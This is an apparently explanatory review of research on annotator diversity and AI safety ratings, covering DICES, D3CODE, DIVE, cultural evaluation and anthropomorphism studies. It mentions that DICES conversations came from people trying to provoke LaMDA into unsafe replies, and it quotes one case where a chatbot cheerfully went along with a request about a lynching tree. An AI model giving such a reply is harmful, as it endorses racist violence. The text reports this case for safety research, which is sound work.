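Language-processing papers still often omit details about their annotators. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Authors reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4 per cent of tasks, but mentioned training for only 18.7 per cent and language proficiency for 24.0 per cent. Reporting was not consistently better in papers on subjective topics such as hate speech, where an annotator's background matters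 most.

The study also looked at a checklist that the field's main conferences introduced in 2022. Reporting was already improving, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no substantial immediate jump after the checklist was introduced. They can't tell what would have happened without it, and they didn't study *CrowdWorkSheets*. Still, if a checklist backed by major conferences had little visible effect, a voluntary form probably won't change the field on its own. Díaz and colleagues had suggested that conferences use their submission rules to encourage documentation.

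### Offence, participation and culture

Díaz also co-wrote four papers on problems that careful documentation can't solve. They consist mostly of arguments, so they are more useful for identifying what a method leaves out than for measuring how much the omission matters.

In *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (2022), Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues argue that offensiveness depends on the relationship between speaker and audience. Using examples from the queer community, they describe how marginalised people use rude language to resist norms that harm them. A word that is an insult from a stranger may signal solidarity between friends. Even carefully chosen annotators can't reliably tell the difference if they see each tweet in isolation, as in the invented toxicity dataset.

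*Power to the People?*, by Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), examines when involving the public in AI development gives people real influence. Its examples include African researchers building translation tools for their own languages and a Māori organisation that kept control of its community's speech data. In both cases, the community had a say in the project's purpose, which paid annotators usually don't have. The authors warn that companies can present consultation as participation while keeping the decisions and most of the benefits. By that standard, recruiting more diverse annotators improves representation without sharing power with them.

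In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew, Bergman and colleagues review proposals to replace human research participants with language models. Supporters hope to cut costs and collect more varied data. Agnew and colleagues reply that a model imitating a group doesn't include anyone from that group, so its members can't object, explain themselves or influence the work. This argument is strong when the aim is to give people a voice, but weaker for a task such as finding typing errors, where a developer only needs the right answer.

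Many developers now have software propose labels and people correct them. In the video study, this cut labelling time by 35 per cent for most volunteers. Munir and colleagues warn that people tend to accept plausible suggestions, which could hide disagreement before anyone can record it.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) apply a similar concern to image generators in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They call an evaluation "thin" if it reduces cultural representation to a simple score, such as whether an image contains the right kind of clothing. In workshops in South Asia, they asked participants how they interpreted generated images of their own cultures, and used the discussions to propose measures that communities help to define. Such workshops can reveal objections that a developer would never have put on a rating scale. But they are slow, and a few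 groups can't represent a whole region, so a developer would still need larger surveys to find out how common an objection is.

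## Google research on chatbots: safety ratings and user studies

From 2022, Díaz and his colleagues also collected their own safety ratings. They recruited annotators by background and asked dozens of them to judge the same item. In the older adults' sentiment dataset, only about four people labelled each text, so two groups' labels could differ partly because the groups had read different texts. When everyone judges the same conversations, researchers can rule out that explanation and check whether one group objects to a particular reply more than another does.

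### The DICES dataset

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), on which Díaz was third author, presents two sets of chatbot conversations with safety ratings. DICES stands for Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety. The conversations came from a collection of about 8,000 in which people had tried to provoke LaMDA into giving an unsafe answer. Each conversation had at most five turns, and annotators judged the chatbot's last reply.

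| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Annotators recruited | 123, all in the US | 173, in the US and India |
| Annotators removed for poor work | 19 | 13 |
| Ratings per conversation | 104 after removals | 60 to 70 |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |

In DICES-350, every annotator rated every conversation. Of the 104 whose ratings the team kept, 57 were women and 47 men; 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. The team had aimed for equal age groups, but 49 of the 104 were in the youngest group, Gen Z.

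The safety questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand or a celebrity. Annotators could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Any "yes" made that person's overall rating unsafe. If there was no "yes", any "unsure" made it unsure. Just over 60 per cent of the 36,400 overall ratings were safe, 33 per cent unsafe and 6 per cent unsure.

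These shares don't show how often LaMDA gave unsafe responses, because the team deliberately drew about half the conversations from those already labelled unsafe. The one-"yes" rule also magnifies mistakes. A rater with a 1 per cent chance of accidentally ticking "yes" on each of the 16 questions would rate about 15 per cent of harmless conversations unsafe (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

DICES-350 also includes labels from Google's trust-and-safety experts, who write the guidelines that annotators follow. One expert labelled each conversation and a pool of five checked the label. The crowd's majority vote differed from the expert label on 34 per cent of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30 per cent, and the reverse happened in 4 per cent.

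A developer who replaced the experts with a majority vote of this balanced crowd would pass about 105 of the 350 conversations that the experts considered unsafe. Recruiting a diverse crowd doesn't by itself make a safety test stricter, especially if a vote discards the objections of 40 people out of 104. A companion study that Google Research lists on Díaz's profile linked the disagreements to the structure and content of the conversations and to the reasons people gave. It recommends against treating the expert label as ground truth. That seems sensible for questions of offence, but an expert is probably the better judge of whether a reply breaks a written policy.

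### What the multilevel analysis found

In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) tested for patterns across 101,286 safety ratings that 252 annotators gave to 1,340 chatbot conversations. In one conversation they use as an example, a person wrote "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. About 16 of the 23 Black annotators rated this unsafe, compared with 9 of the 25 White annotators.

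A simple comparison of averages would mislead here, because one unusually strict person who rates hundreds of conversations could make a whole group look strict. The team therefore used a multilevel model, which separates several influences on each rating:

tendency to rate unsafe = overall baseline + annotator's strictness + conversation's severity + effects of group membership

The model converts this tendency into probabilities of "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe". Because it is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each effect and the probability that the effect is real and large enough to matter.

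Ethnicity alone made no clear difference to safety ratings, and the evidence for an effect of gender alone was uncertain. The combination of ethnicity and gender mattered more. South Asian women were more likely than White annotators to rate a conversation as something other than safe, while East Asian women were 53.5 per cent less likely than White men to rate one unsafe. Severity affected Indigenous annotators' ratings the most. Their estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose from 20 per cent for benign conversations to 53 per cent for extreme ones, compared with a difference of 11 points for White annotators.

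The model estimated that Indigenous annotators with no more than a high school education were 3.12 times as likely as comparable White annotators to report unsafe content. But only ten annotators were Indigenous, and the 95 per cent range ran from 0.79 to 15.71, which is compatible with no effect. More Indigenous annotators should be recruited before conclusions are drawn about them.

Homan and colleagues write in their results that older annotators gave fewer safe ratings, but in their discussion that younger annotators were more likely to answer "unsafe", so their result for age is unusable as it stands.

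The largest differences were between phases of data collection. South Asian annotators, for example, reacted far more strongly to the 350 conversations in the last phase than to the earlier 990. The last phase contained more unsafe content, so the team suggests that annotators of colour are more sensitive to it. But the earlier phases used annotators in India and the United States, while the last used only annotators in the United States, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the conversations from that of the annotators.

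### Offensiveness in 21 countries

For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked more than 4,000 annotators from 21 countries to judge how offensive over 4,500 English sentences were. They balanced the annotators by gender and age and grouped the countries into eight regions. Annotators also answered questions about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity.

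Judgements varied substantially between regions, and annotators' moral values helped explain the variation. The companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), identifies care and purity as the most important moral concerns. Someone who values purity highly might object to a sexual joke that another person in the same country would ignore.

Because the survey was taken at one time, it can show that moral values and judgements of offence are correlated, but not that the values cause the judgements. The sentences were all in English, and in many of the 21 countries, people who read English well enough to judge an insult are unlikely to be typical of the population.

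### Generated images

Díaz co-authored *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), which describes *DIVE*, a dataset of images made by AI from written prompts. The team recruited 637 annotators in 30 groups of similar size, each defined by a combination of characteristics, such as Black women of Gen Z or Latino men of Gen X. Each person rated about 50 of the 1,000 prompts and their images on a five-point scale for harm to themselves and harm to others.

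Group differences were small. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man for harm to herself was 0.55, where 0.50 means no difference. The largest ethnic difference was between Black and White annotators, with a probability of 0.57. The probability for Gen Z and Gen X was 0.503, a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

Rastogi and colleagues also measured how closely each group held together, using an index from Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*:

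group association = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

A value of 1 means that a group's members agree with each other no more than with outsiders. Women scored 1.04 and Black annotators 1.12, but Gen Z Black annotators scored about 1.4. A study that recorded only gender or only age would have missed this group.

To test whether such differences change decisions, the team repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everybody else. Of the 450 images in the bias category, the Black, Latino and South Asian groups each flagged between 24 and 28 that the other annotators would probably have passed, or about 6 per cent. The share among ordinary images is probably lower, because the team had favoured images that had divided earlier annotators.

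Rastogi and colleagues found that annotators trained in safety policy missed many images that the diverse group considered biased, but in DICES the experts were stricter than the crowd. The teams combined ratings differently, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. DICES used a majority vote. For DIVE, the team took the higher of each person's two harm scores, then the most common score for each image. The number of missed images also depends on the score at which an image counts as unsafe.

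### How much do groups explain?

The main objection to this research is that age, gender and ethnicity may be poor predictors of how a person will rate a conversation. If most disagreement occurs within demographic groups, a developer could recruit a perfectly balanced set of raters and still not know why they disagree.

The multilevel analysis supports the objection less than it first appears to. A model that used only the identity of the annotator and the conversation accounted for 58.8 per cent of the variation in ratings. Adding demographics and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4 per cent. Demographics could add little because the first model's estimates of each annotator's strictness already included any strictness associated with age or ethnicity. Without those individual estimates, demographics and phase accounted for 28.1 per cent, but this figure overstates the contribution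 of demographics because phase had the largest effect.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, offer a better measure. They estimated how much annotators differ in overall strictness, then how far that variation shrinks once a model knows their demographics or their cultural zone. A cultural zone is a set of countries with similar values and history, based on the World Values Survey. Their analysis covers eight datasets, three of which Díaz helped to create:

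| Dataset | Reduction from demographics | Reduction from cultural zone |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| DIVE | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| D3CODE (no data on ethnicity) | 0.8% | 5.2% |

In DICES-990, demographics and cultural zone together accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation. The remaining 87 per cent was between people in the same categories. This strongly supports the objection, because Aroyo led DICES and has no obvious reason to play down its group differences.

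Two cultural groups can be equally strict on average while objecting to different things, so Saakyan and colleagues also looked for items that a majority of one group would probably consider unsafe but the others would not. In DICES-990 they found 130 such conversations, or 13 per cent, and in 107 of them only the annotators in India objected. Across most of the datasets the share was about 10 per cent. The result depends heavily on the cut-off. When the team required a probability above 70 per cent instead of 50, the overall share fell to about 3 per cent.

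Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions about DICES. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes the demographic signal as weak, probably because judging harm is complicated. In *Are we chasing ghosts?*, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026) analysed only the bias ratings. They compared the division within each group to that within random groups of the same size, scoring the result from −1 to 1. Ethnicity had the strongest effect in both DICES sets, but the significant values ranged only from −0.133 to 0.091, and most conversations caused little polarisation. Their explanation of what a positive value means contradicts their formula, so the sizes of the values are more informative than their signs.

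Factors other than group membership must explain most of the differences in ratings. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, fitted a simple set of rules to each DICES-350 annotator's ratings and compared it with rules fitted to the expert labels. Some annotators answered "unsafe" when the person had written something harmful, even if the chatbot's reply was fine, apparently because they had misunderstood the task. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't settle whether such replies were safe.

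These findings matter because a developer can fix unclear instructions without recruiting new annotators. But the 123 annotators in this analysis include the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so some of the apparent misunderstanding may be carelessness.

Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups. Millennials, for instance, were less tolerant than older annotators when a chatbot responded kindly to a claim that the Earth is flat and then changed the subject. Each group had only a few dozen people, so some such differences will arise by chance on conversations that closely divided the annotators.

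The pattern also appears in data from outside Google. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies. Men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Yet agreement about toxicity was only 0.38 within each gender, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so people of the same gender often disagreed too.

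The same team trained models on the ratings and found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than taking a majority vote. This gives some support to Díaz's earlier argument, although keeping every rating also provides about three times as many judgements to learn from, which may explain part of the gain.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) survey 70 works on building models that reflect varied human preferences. They consider demographic labels defensible for defining and checking whose views a dataset covers, but not for assuming that a group has one typical view. The evidence from DICES, DIVE and D3CODE fits this distinction well. A developer who wants to predict an individual's rating should collect that person's earlier ratings or values, but one who wants to avoid missing a harm still has good reason to recruit a wide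 range of raters.

Díaz and his colleagues have worked on making safety ratings cheaper to collect. *Diversity-Aware Annotation for Conversational AI Safety* (Parrish, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of collecting ratings that prioritizes catching safety problems. The method found more of the problems that minority groups had flagged, without reducing overall precision.

### Reactions to humanlike AI

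A chatbot's manner can affect people even when its answers are safe. Díaz's most recent studies, two experiments and a set of focus groups, examine this effect by looking at anthropomorphism.

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people rely more on a chatbot that talks as they do. The researchers recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Participants answered questions using suggestions from a language model, which wrote either in standard American English or in the participants' own style.

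Speakers of African American English and speakers of Queer slang both relied more on the standard-English model. The African American English speakers also trusted and preferred it, but the Queer slang speakers did not. Only the Queer slang speakers felt a stronger sense of social presence, as if somebody were there, when the model used their own style.

Because the team controlled how the model wrote, the study is good evidence that style affects reliance, but it doesn't establish why. Participants may dislike any machine that imitates their community, or they may have noticed that this one did it badly. Greater reliance also isn't necessarily better, since the model's suggestions can be wrong.

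The second experiment returned to Díaz's early interest in age. It compared how 1,530 American adults from four generations, aged 18 to 78, judged answers from a simulated language model. The researchers varied whether the system used text alone or text with speech, and whether it called itself "I" or "the system".

Adding speech made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate in every generation. The system's use of "I" had no consistent effect. Developers worried about excessive trust should therefore probably pay more attention to the voice than to the pronoun, at least in short exchanges like these.

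Gen Z participants saw the system as less human than other generations did and trusted it less. Baby boomers were more likely to check its answers about medication and health disorders, while Gen Z was more likely to check its answers about cooking. The experiment supports a causal claim about speech, which the researchers controlled, but not about generation. Researchers can't tell from a single survey whether Gen Z is sceptical because of its age or because of when it grew up. People may also check answers less often than they say they would.

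For *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (CHI 2026), Díaz and his co-authors held focus groups with 30 professionals in six kinds of job, from machine learning engineering to communications. The participants had no settled idea of what "humanlike" meant, and their concerns ranged from individual users to whole professions and society. The researchers mapped each hazard to the meaning of "humanlike" behind it.

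These focus groups, like the South Asian workshops on image generators, can identify concerns but can't measure how common they are. The participants' worries also aren't evidence that the harms occur.
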